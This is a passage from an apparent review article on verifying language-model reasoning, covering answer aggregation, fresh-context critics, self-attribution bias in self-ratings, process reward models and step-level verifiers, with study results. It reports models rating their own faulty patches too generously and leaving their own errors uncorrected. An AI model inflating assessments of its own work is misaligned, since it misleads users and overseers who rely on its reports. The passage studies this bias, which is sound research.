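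The choice of training problems mattered a lot. Zhao and colleagues called a set of eight solutions hard if its most common answer was wrong. Training only on hard sets barely helped, and training on all the sets barely helped either, because most were easy. Hard sets mixed with a modest share of easy ones worked best, presumably because the model had to learn both when to overrule the majority and when to accept it. This training requires an answer key. Each contest also has only 30 problems, though the researchers averaged over many samples of each.

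Lee and colleagues combined the results of eight runs without an answer key or training. Each run could involve up to 100 searches and other tool calls, too much text to fit into one prompt. They gave an ordinary model tools to list the eight final answers, search within a run and read chosen passages, so it could check a claim against the evidence the run had found. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the average score over six sets of tasks was 30.0 for a single run, 42.6 when the model read only the eight final answers, and 47.9 when it could also search the runs. Combining the runs this way added about 6% to their cost.

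The advantage was largest on long medical answers, where a single run scored 8.7, an aggregator that saw only the final answers scored 15.7, and one that could inspect the runs scored 28.0. Another language model graded these answers against criteria specific to each question.

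## Does a critic that has not seen the original reasoning find more errors?

Voting compares only final answers, whereas a critic reads the argument. The simplest approach is to ask the model that wrote the argument to check it in the same conversation. Fresh-context critique gives the argument to a new instance, often of the same model. Experiments show fairly clearly that models judge work too leniently when the conversation presents it as their own. There is much less evidence that a fresh critic finds more errors overall.

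### What to hide from the critic

A critic can be "fresh" in several ways, depending on what it doesn't see.

| What the critic does not see | What this should prevent | What the critic loses |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Hints about the answer the user wants, and loyalty to earlier decisions | Requirements, definitions and assumptions agreed earlier |
| The hidden reasoning, which many models write before their visible answer | Following the same path to the same mistake | Intermediate steps that it could have checked |
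| The authorship | Leniency toward its own work, or harshness toward another's | Very little |
| The conclusion | The pull toward confirming it | The chance to check whether the argument supports it |

Pasting an argument into a new session prevents the critic from seeing the earlier conversation, the hidden reasoning and usually who wrote the argument. Hiding the conclusion takes more work, because someone has to turn the argument into questions that don't reveal the answer. If enough of the argument is hidden, the critique becomes independent re-derivation. Most experiments change more than one of these conditions at once, so it is often unclear which change affected the results.

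### Early attempts at self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer with the original reasoning in view, and then answer again, with no outside help. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, and the request for a review may have pushed the model toward one of them.

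Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of those gains depended on the answer key, because the researchers had used it to stop the process once the answer was right. With this help, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. The key protected right answers from revision, which is the hard part of the task. Suppose a model is right with probability a, and that a review fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability s. Accuracy after the review is then

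a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

This is higher than a only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). For a model that is right 95.5% of the time, the review must be at least 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. For a model that is right 76% of the time, a ratio of a little over 3 is enough. A critic reviewing a strong model therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate, unless somebody checks the critic's objections before acting on them.

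Letting several instances criticise one another did not solve the problem either. Three instances of GPT-3.5 that debated the same word problems for two rounds reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses in total, while a plain vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

These models are long outdated, and the result had exceptions even when they were current. According to the 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, self-correction can work when models get reliable external feedback or extensive training for it. Developers have since trained reasoning models on many chains of reasoning that include finding and fixing mistakes.

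### Hiding the draft

The same year, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried hiding a model's draft from the model while it checked the facts. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft's factual claims.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

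If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, for example, one question might be "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and answers in one go with the draft in its context, so it can repeat the draft's mistakes. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other answers. A further version adds a step that compares each answer with the draft.

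The researchers had Llama 65B, an early open model, write biographies, and an automatic fact-checker scored them. The plain drafts scored 55.9, the joint version 60.8 and the factored version 63.7. With the explicit comparison, the score rose to 71.4. Hiding the draft added about 3 points, and comparing the draft with the new answers side by side added almost 8. The biographies also shrank from 16.6 facts on average to 12.3, so part of the gain came from leaving claims out.

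On a task of listing the members of a category, the factored version also did slightly better with open questions (22% of the final names were correct) than with yes-or-no questions (19%). The test set had only 55 questions, so this is weak evidence on its own. But a yes-or-no question has to state the claim it tests, and the researchers saw that ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether or not they were true.

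A more recent experiment, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), isolates the effect of a model seeing its own earlier answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and chose again. In half the trials, the researchers hid its first answer by replacing it with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. With the first answer visible, it switched only when the advice contradicted that answer.

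More switching does not necessarily mean better answers, and a model that can't see its first answer may give a different one by chance. Still, the experiment shows that a model is more likely to keep an answer it can see, even when it gave no reasons for it. The researchers also found that models erred in the opposite direction, giving contradictory advice more weight than its stated accuracy justified. This matters when an author has to decide which of a critic's objections to accept.

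### The same error in two places

A model that misses an error may not know enough to recognise it, or it may know enough and still not object. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong solution either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. Chat models can distinguish the two because markers in the conversation show who wrote each part. In the simplest example, the planted answer to 1 + 1 was 3. The model corrected this when it came from the user, but ended its turn without comment when the answer appeared to be its own.

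Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without a reasoning mode. The tests ranged from trivial sums to multi-step competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

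Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the planted errors without the word and 79.3% with it. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89.4%. The models could evidently correct most of these mistakes but did not start to do so.

The blind spot plausibly comes from the training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the examples that developers use to teach models to answer questions. The typical example contained none in several widely used collections, but 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. After Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's.

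The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, so it is a poor guide to how many real mistakes a fresh critic would catch. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these were presented to the same models as someone else's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, up from none. A model's own errors are more likely than planted ones to come from gaps in its knowledge, which a new session cannot fill.

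In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models rejected most of their own false claims in a new session, but those claims were short and easy to check in isolation. Mistakes inside longer solutions are probably harder to find, even for a critic working in a new session.

### Ratings of one's own work

In many systems, a model rates work before anyone uses it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether the position of the work in the conversation affects the rating. They used software problems from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and requests with automated tests. A model wrote a patch (a change to the code) and rated its correctness from 0 to 10 in the same reply, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new context where the patch appeared in the user's message. The tests then showed which patches worked.

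The researchers evaluated the ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5, and rating every working patch above every faulty one gives 1.

| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
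|---|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same reply | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The loss came mainly from higher ratings for faulty patches, where a user needed a warning. Ratings for working patches changed less. The leniency persisted in later turns that no longer contained the model's hidden reasoning, so a model can rate its own work too generously without rereading that reasoning.

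When the patches came from a different model, AUROC was 0.99 in all three positions. This suggests that models respond to something in their own work, not only to where it appears in the conversation. If developers test a reviewer on a fixed set of other models' code, it may therefore look reliable but do worse on its own.

Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. This seems to conflict with Tsui's result that reasoning models have almost no blind spot. But Tsui asked models to continue a solution containing a planted error, and a reasoning model can work through the problem again. Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge work they had just produced and presumably had found convincing. Being able to recover from a visible slip may not help much with a mistake the model already missed while reasoning.

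### Does it matter who the critic thinks wrote it?

Khullar and colleagues also showed models the patch in a new context and changed only its stated author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, another model or nobody. The researchers concluded that explicit labels matter little compared with the structure of the conversation.

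Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a clear effect of labels in a study of ten recent models. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored all 300 selections for qualities such as originality and coherence on a scale from 1 to 7. Because every selection used the same prewritten sentences, no judge could recognise its own writing style.

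Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than the rest, but most of this was not favouritism. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own selections 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the other eight showed no remaining preference for their own work.

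Labels changed the judges' scores. The researchers paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and described each one as either the judge's "own selection" or the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own selection" label, whether or not the label was true, and the difference was in the same direction for all ten judges. Six judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

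The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 on a seven-point scale equals about 0.7 on Khullar's scale, only slightly more than the half-point differences that Khullar and colleagues considered small. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the overall score shifted by only 0.2 points out of ten, which could easily go unnoticed among half-point differences. Labels raised the scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered those for feasibility.

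The tasks also differ. A judge can look for a bug in a patch but can't determine how original a list of story elements is just by inspecting it, so the judge may rely more on the label. Chae and colleagues did not test questions with a known answer, so this explanation is a guess.

The two biases also have different consequences. If a label raises every score by the same amount, more work passes a fixed cutoff, but the ranking and AUROC stay the same. The bias that Khullar and colleagues found raises the scores of faulty work more than those of good work, so changing the cutoff can't fully correct it. Telling the critic that a rival wrote the argument would probably make it harsher, but not necessarily better at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. Leaving authorship out avoids both problems and takes no extra effort.

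### Does a fresh review find more?

Better ratings don't guarantee that a critic finds more errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested error detection directly on 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. One script, for example, named the wrong company as the inventor of a software standard. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

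Song counted a finding as correct if its location and keywords matched a planted error closely enough. In the table, precision (P) is the share of findings that were correct, and recall (R) is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both P and R are high. All figures are averages over reviews.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Findings per piece | Precision | Recall | F1 |
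|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The piece only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Single self-review | The whole conversation | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The piece and the original request | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | The conversation and the first review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance). It did not clearly beat a single self-review (p = 0.26), which found slightly more of the planted errors but raised more false alarms. A fresh session is therefore the better place for a second review, but it is unclear whether it is also better for the first.

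The first version of Song's paper claimed more, but it tested only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2 and the single self-review 25.7. In the second run, the self-review scored higher, 28.6 to 25.0. Song later found that 92% of the findings in the self-review's third run appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Song excluded that run because the findings might not have been genuine model output. Including it would have made the fresh session's advantage statistically significant.

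A difference in language complicates even the remaining advantage. The pieces were in Korean, and the model reviewed them in Korean in the original session but in English in a fresh one. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have made its findings harder to match against Korean descriptions of the errors. Song cannot tell which effect was larger.

By this count, about two in three of the fresh critic's findings were false alarms, though some may have been real problems that nobody had planted or correct findings that the matching program missed. A user would still have to read 4.5 objections, on average, to find 1.4 of the 5 planted errors. A fresh critic's output is therefore best treated as a list of places to check, because an author model that accepts objections too readily, as Kumaran's results suggest it might, could damage a good argument while trying to repair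 it.

Repeating the review in new sessions finds more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up that reuses the same reviews, two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the planted errors. One fresh review by the same model plus one by a different model found 56.7%, although the different model may have been a better reviewer.

A fresh session reviewing the draft of Song's first paper found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that did not match the tables. Another fresh session then found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names, which the earlier session had missed.

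### What a fresh critic shares with the author

A new session of the same model has the same weights as the session that wrote the reasoning, so it is probably wrong about the same things. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of this. It tested how well models find wrong steps in reasoning about sound recordings, both in their own chains and in other models' chains. Four of the six models that both wrote and checked chains did worse on their own. The gap was widest for the two strongest of the six, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1.

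The comparison is imperfect, because a strong model's remaining mistakes may be harder for any critic to find. But its result fits the low catch rate in Tsui's test with natural errors.

Using a different model as the critic can reduce this overlap. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes checking by the same model, by another model from the same family (such as a larger version of Llama 3) and by a model from a different family. But any critic that reads the argument, even one from a different family, takes on its terms, its framing of the question and its selection of considerations, which makes it hard to notice an alternative the argument never mentions.

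### What it loses

A critic that hasn't seen the request cannot tell whether the work does what the user asked. It may object to an assumption the user agreed to for the sake of argument, or miss that a word is no longer used as it was defined at the start. In Song's first experiment, the fresh critic found 13% of the errors about the setting in which the work would run, while the single self-review found 18%. Song did not test whether this difference was more than chance.

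However, a fresh reviewer given the original request scored lower in that experiment than one without it, and found only 9% of the errors about the setting. In the follow-up, leaving out the request raised the F1 of two weaker models from another company by 2 to 3 points and made almost no difference to the stronger GPT-5.4. These differences are small and may be noise. Most of the planted errors were also visible in the pieces themselves, so the experiments were unlikely to show what a critic misses when it doesn't know the requirements.

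When an argument depends on an earlier discussion, a sensible compromise is to give the critic a short neutral brief. It would include the question, the agreed definitions and any fixed assumptions, but leave out the drafts, the reasoning behind them, the author's name and the user's preferred answer. None of these experiments tested such a brief. Whoever writes it also has to avoid passing on the author's mistakes, which is hard for the author to do.

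## How do step-level verifiers find the first wrong step?

A step-level verifier checks a chain of reasoning in order and either identifies the first wrong step or passes the whole chain. The task is narrower than that of a critic that reads a whole argument and returns a list of objections, many of them false alarms. Steps after the first wrong one may be wrong only because they build on it, so it makes sense to start the repair there and keep the earlier steps.

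Most step-level verifiers are process reward models, which score every step. They work fairly well on school mathematics and less well on olympiad problems. Their quality depends heavily on their training labels, and the labels that are easiest to produce don't quite measure whether a step is correct.

### Scoring the answer or scoring each step

The simpler alternative is an outcome reward model, which gives the whole chain one score. Its training labels take almost no work to produce, because a program can compare each final answer with an answer key. But a single score does not show where a chain went wrong, and the model rewards a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is bad.

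In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer alone. On grade-school problems, both led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but getting the steps right required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.4% of those from their best system had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

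Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected step labels on a much larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). For their dataset, PRM800K, people marked about 800,000 steps as good, neutral or bad, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. A process reward model trained on such labels chose one solution out of 1,860 for each test problem, and its choice was right 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model was right 72.4% of the time, and a majority vote 69.6%.

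Hand labels are expensive and contain mistakes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) notes that annotators qualified for PRM800K by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. The labelling also stopped at the first bad step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out everything a chain does after an error, including any repair, which current reasoning models do sometimes make.

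### Labels from sampled continuations

Peiyi Wang and colleagues replaced the annotators with extra sampling in *Math-Shepherd* (2024). They cut a chain after a given step, had a model write several continuations from there, and counted how many reached the known answer. With K continuations, the score of step t is

score(t) = (continuations from steps 1 to t that reach the right answer) / K

Suppose a baker makes 12 trays of 15 rolls, sells two thirds of the rolls loose, and sells the rest in bags of 4 at $3 a bag. The bags bring in $45. A model asked for that total writes the six steps below, and we sample eight continuations after each step.

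| Step | What the model wrote | Continuations that reach $45 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 15 = 180 rolls | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Two thirds of 180 is 120, so 120 rolls go loose | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 180 − 120 = 60 rolls remain | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 60 ÷ 4 = 12 bags | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 × $3 = $36 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| 6 | The bags bring in $36 | 0 of 8 | 0 |

The score falls to zero at step 4, where the model should have written 15 bags. Step 5 also scores zero, although its multiplication is correct, because every continuation from there starts with the wrong number of bags. The first zero therefore identifies the wrong step. The score of 7 out of 8 at the start is noise from one continuation that made its own mistake.

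Math-Shepherd turns these shares into good-or-bad labels, for example by calling a step good if at least one continuation succeeds. The process reward model learns to predict the labels from the text alone, so after training it needs neither an answer key nor further continuations. Producing the labels still takes a lot of computation, because even this short chain needs 48 continuations.

### Why a chance of success is not correctness

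The share of successful continuations estimates a particular model's chance of reaching the right answer from a given point. That chance depends on the step, but also on how hard the rest of the problem is, how capable the model is, and whether it notices or ignores a mistake. Pisano and Navigli say that labels based on this share measure "utility rather than intrinsic correctness".

A sound step can therefore score low. If a model takes a correct first step on a hard problem but can finish from there only 2% of the time, all eight continuations will fail with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so the step will usually get the label "bad". A stronger model would not always help. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the rules let a player push a box into a corner, but nobody can get it out again, so even a perfect player would fail from there.

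A bad step can also score high. If a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, the method is invalid but the result is right. Every competent continuation will then reach the right answer, so the step will get a perfect score.

Bad steps with high scores are probably common on easy problems. In Jia and Mu's tests on grade-school mathematics, Gemma-2-9B nearly always reached the right answer despite an altered step, so labeling steps by their continuations would have marked nearly all the altered steps as good.

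The same ambiguity affects verifiers that learn from final results without sampled continuations. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a model so that its score after each token predicts the score of the finished response. In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as the remaining numbers turn out right. The recovery is reasonable in a forecast of the final score, but it is misleading as a sign of whether the list so far contains an error, because the 10 is still there.

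### Other ways to label steps

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model, Qwen3-32B, check each solution 16 times, then labelled every step by majority vote. This applies self-consistency to verdicts on steps instead of final answers, and it doesn't require people, continuations or an answer key. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves, without looking at the model's labels. The voted labels agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single check.

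Like any vote, this method misses mistakes that the model makes every time. But it is the only automatic method here that needs neither a known answer nor a formal language, so it is the easiest to try on philosophical arguments.

A second approach is to build the chains so that the labels are known in advance. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a chain of symbolic logic that a prover has confirmed. They insert an error at a chosen step, recompute the later steps as if the false conclusion were true, and use the prover to confirm that the altered step does not follow from the earlier ones. For structural errors, such as using a rule backwards, they run a different check. A model then translates the original and altered chains into ordinary language. The two chains read equally smoothly and differ from a known step onwards.

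Pisano and Navigli do something similar with planning problems, such as stacking blocks or moving cargo, and get almost a million labelled steps from them. A planning program scores each move by rule:

- 0 for a move that the rules don't allow
- 0.25 for a dead end, such as the box in the corner
- 0.5 for a move that forces the best plan to go back to an earlier state
- 0.75 for a valid move that is not part of any best plan
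- 1 for a move that is part of a best plan

These labels are exact, but only a zero marks an invalid step. The other four levels grade how useful a valid step is, so 0.25 doesn't mean "probably wrong". Exact labels therefore don't settle what a step score should mean.

### From step scores to one score

A process reward model can also choose among several chains, but it must first combine each chain's step scores into one. Three rules for doing this are common, and they can disagree. For example, they can rank a chain of 20 steps that each score 0.95 differently against a chain of five steps that score 0.99, 0.99, 0.50, 0.99 and 0.99.

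| Rule | 20-step chain | 5-step chain | Preferred chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.50 | 20-step |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.48 | 5-step |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5-step |

The minimum rule scores a chain by its lowest-scoring step. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which estimates the chance that every step is right by treating the scores as independent probabilities. It penalises long chains even when no single step looks suspicious. The last-step rule makes sense only if scores stay low after an error, or if the last score reflects the whole chain.

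Gan and colleagues designed a verifier for which the last score does reflect the whole chain. It estimates two probabilities for each step: b, that the step breaks a chain that was valid until then, and r, that it repairs a chain that contained an error. If v is the probability that the chain contains no unresolved error, then

v_t = v_(t−1)(1 − b_t) + (1 − v_(t−1)) r_t

If v is 0.9 before a step with b = 0.2 and r = 0.1, it becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 afterwards. A chain can regain a high score if it includes a correction, such as "wait, that was wrong" followed by the right step, which is what we want when choosing an answer. To find the first wrong step, we would instead look for the step where v first fell, even if a later step corrected the error.

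The usual way to find the first error is to pick a threshold and report the first step that scores below it. This doesn't require combining the step scores into one.

### How good are they at finding it?

ProcessBench is the standard test. Rahman and colleagues describe it as a set of 3,400 solutions, written by 12 models to problems from grade-school to olympiad level, in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. A verifier has to identify the same step, or classify all steps as correct if the experts found no error.

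Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the right step, and c the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

Song's F1 had the same form but combined precision and recall. With the F1 used here, a verifier that passes every solution scores zero, even though its c is 100%. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports both parts of the score for its own verifier. On the grade-school problems, the verifier located 63.8% of first errors and passed 88.6% of correct solutions, for an F1 of 74.2. On the olympiad-level set, Omni-MATH, it located only 27.7% of first errors and passed 72.6% of correct solutions, for an F1 of 40.1.

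The table gives average F1 over the four sets of problems in ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Training labels | F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd | 28.9 | Sun and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers only | 44.9 | Nikulkov |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, FreePRM method | Final answers only | 53.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PRM800K, by hand | 56.5 | Sun and colleagues |
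| GPT-4o, prompted as a critic | None for this task | 61.9 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B, writes out its reasoning | Votes over 16 checks | 65.7 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, with break and repair | A fifth of PRM800K, plus final answers | 65.8 | Gan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B, gives verdicts only | Votes over 16 checks | 67.5 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step labels | 78.3 | Nikulkov |

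The verifiers differ in size and base model, so most rows don't compare the labels fairly. The best comparison is between Math-Shepherd labels (28.9) and hand labels (56.5) on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Their scores were close on grade-school problems (62.5 and 68.2) but far apart on Omni-MATH (7.7 and 44.3). We'd expect this gap if the Math-Shepherd verifier had learned to predict success, because success is unlikely on an olympiad problem even when every step so far is correct.

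Noisy labels do less damage if the training allows for them. Sun and colleagues used even cruder labels, marking every step right if the final answer was right and wrong otherwise. But they let the model put some of its probability on a third option, a "buffer" for unclear steps, and gave the last step extra weight. The resulting model scored 53.0 on problems from the same collection.

A verifier's record at choosing correct answers is weak evidence that it can find where a solution goes wrong. When Gan and colleagues trained their verifier only on final answers, it chose correctly among sampled solutions 74.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the full version. But on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step, it scored 56.2, compared with the full version's 65.8.

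In Rahman and colleagues' tests, a verifier that explained each verdict before giving it did slightly worse than one that gave only verdicts, with an F1 of 65.7 compared with 67.5. But when they used the two verifiers to train another model to solve mathematics problems, training with the explaining verifier led to a higher average score on six benchmarks (47.4% compared with 44.1%). So it is still unclear whether written reasoning makes a verifier more reliable, though it does give a human reader something to check.

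Showing a checker the correct answer helped less than taking a vote over 16 checks. Labels from a checker that could see the answer led to an F1 of 66.4, compared with 63.9 for a single check without it and 67.5 for the vote. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker that sees the answer tends to pass flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and to fail sound steps in solutions that don't. This is another reason to hide the conclusion from whoever checks the argument.

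### Judging steps and locating the first error

Most of the verifiers in the table are small. In May 2026, Chi and Wang tested larger general-purpose models on 100 of their synthetic chains, each with 7 to 10 steps.

| Model | Single steps judged correctly | First wrong step located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |
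| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |

Chi and Wang conclude that locating the first error is more than ordinary step classification. The gap could also arise mostly because the chance of a mistake grows with each judgement. To locate a first error at step k, a verifier has to accept k − 1 sound steps and then reject step k, which takes k correct judgements in a row. If each judgement is right 94.1% of the time, independently of the others, the verifier has an 83% chance of locating an error at step 3 and a 74% chance at step 5. Gemini's 82.5% is in that range, though with 100 chains the figure could easily be several points off.

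A verifier that seems accurate on single steps becomes unreliable on long chains because its errors compound, just as errors in the reasoning do. At 94.1% accuracy per step, it would locate an error at step 20 only about 30% of the time, and it would pass a sound 20-step argument equally rarely.

Training a verifier on synthetic logic data helps with logic but carries over only weakly to mathematics. With Chi and Wang's data, a verifier built on Llama 3.1 8B raised its average score for choosing among eight answers to logic problems from 0.528 to 0.591. Its ProcessBench F1 rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, which is still far below the score of a model of about the same size trained on hand-labelled mathematics. Pisano and Navigli report better transfer when they add planning data to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd instead of replacing them, with the largest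 gains outside mathematics.

Logic and mathematics have similar standards of validity, but a verifier trained on one learned little about the other, so we should expect less from step-checking in other fields.

### Cutting the chain at the error

Once a verifier has found the first wrong step, the obvious move is to delete that step and everything after it, then let the model continue from the sound part. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues introduced this form of backtracking in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location* (2023). It works as follows:

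1. A model writes a chain at temperature zero.
2. A person or a verifier marks the first wrong step.
3. The model writes that step again eight times at a higher temperature. The method discards any copies of the wrong step and keeps the most probable of the others.
4. The model continues the chain from the new step.

Supplying the correct location of the first wrong step fixed more wrong answers than it spoiled right ones. The models of the time were much worse at finding that step themselves, and even GPT-4 found it only about half the time.

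Cutting a chain at its first wrong step and continuing from there can be much more efficient than starting again. In the earlier example of 20 steps that are each right 95% of the time, a new chain has a 36% chance of success. If the first error is at step 15, cutting there keeps 14 correct steps and leaves six to write, and the chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or 74%. The real chance is probably lower, because the model's failure at step 15 suggests that the step may be unusually hard.

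It is better to cut too early than too late. Cutting at step 12 wastes some computation by discarding three sound steps, but cutting at step 17 leaves the false step in every new continuation, and a vote among them can't reveal it.

As with self-correction, false alarms matter most when the original chains are usually right. If 900 of 1,000 chains were sound, a verifier as good as Sun and colleagues' was on grade-school problems would wrongly flag about 103 of the sound chains and correctly locate the error in about 64 of the flawed ones. More than half of all cuts would be in sound chains. These false alarms do less harm than a critic's false objections that a model tries to follow, because the model only has to continue from a sound beginning and may well reach the right answer again.

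The chance of success is often a better guide than correctness for deciding where to cut a chain of reasoning. A chain can consist entirely of true statements and still lead nowhere. A verifier that checks correctness would find nothing to cut in such a chain, but a low share of successful continuations would show that it's time to go back. Only correctness matters, however, for deciding whether to believe a finished argument.

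### When software checks every step

A proof assistant such as Lean is the strictest form of step-level verifier. It checks each step against fixed rules and reports an error where a step does not follow. Users do not have to choose a threshold, and the check is as reliable for long proofs as for short ones.

A rejection is less informative than an acceptance because the rejected step may be false, or it may be true but need more detail than the author gave. The step therefore still needs to be checked, as it would with a weaker verifier.

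Most of the effort goes into translating an argument into the formal language, and AI systems now do much of that work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. For the rest, readers had to check ordinary mathematical prose. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results, quotes OpenAI's own warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

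OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a single sign error, a plus where there should be a minus or the reverse. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), which cites the company's announcement, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used.

Counting these as three separate failures would overstate how often the model made mistakes, as well as the evidence for a conclusion if the three papers were treated as separate support for it. Checking one document at a time can also miss the first wrong step, because that step may be in a result the document cites. If the two dependent papers took the construction as given, a verifier could have found that every later step followed and passed them both. A complete Lean proof avoids this problem because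 it includes everything the conclusion depends on, down to the axioms.

A conclusion can also be correct even when a step in its proof is wrong. Leech and colleagues count 14 other proofs in the release that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

Even with a Lean proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, for instance that no definition is mistranslated. Nobody had confirmed this for the formalised results when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

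## Does deriving the conclusion again add independent evidence?

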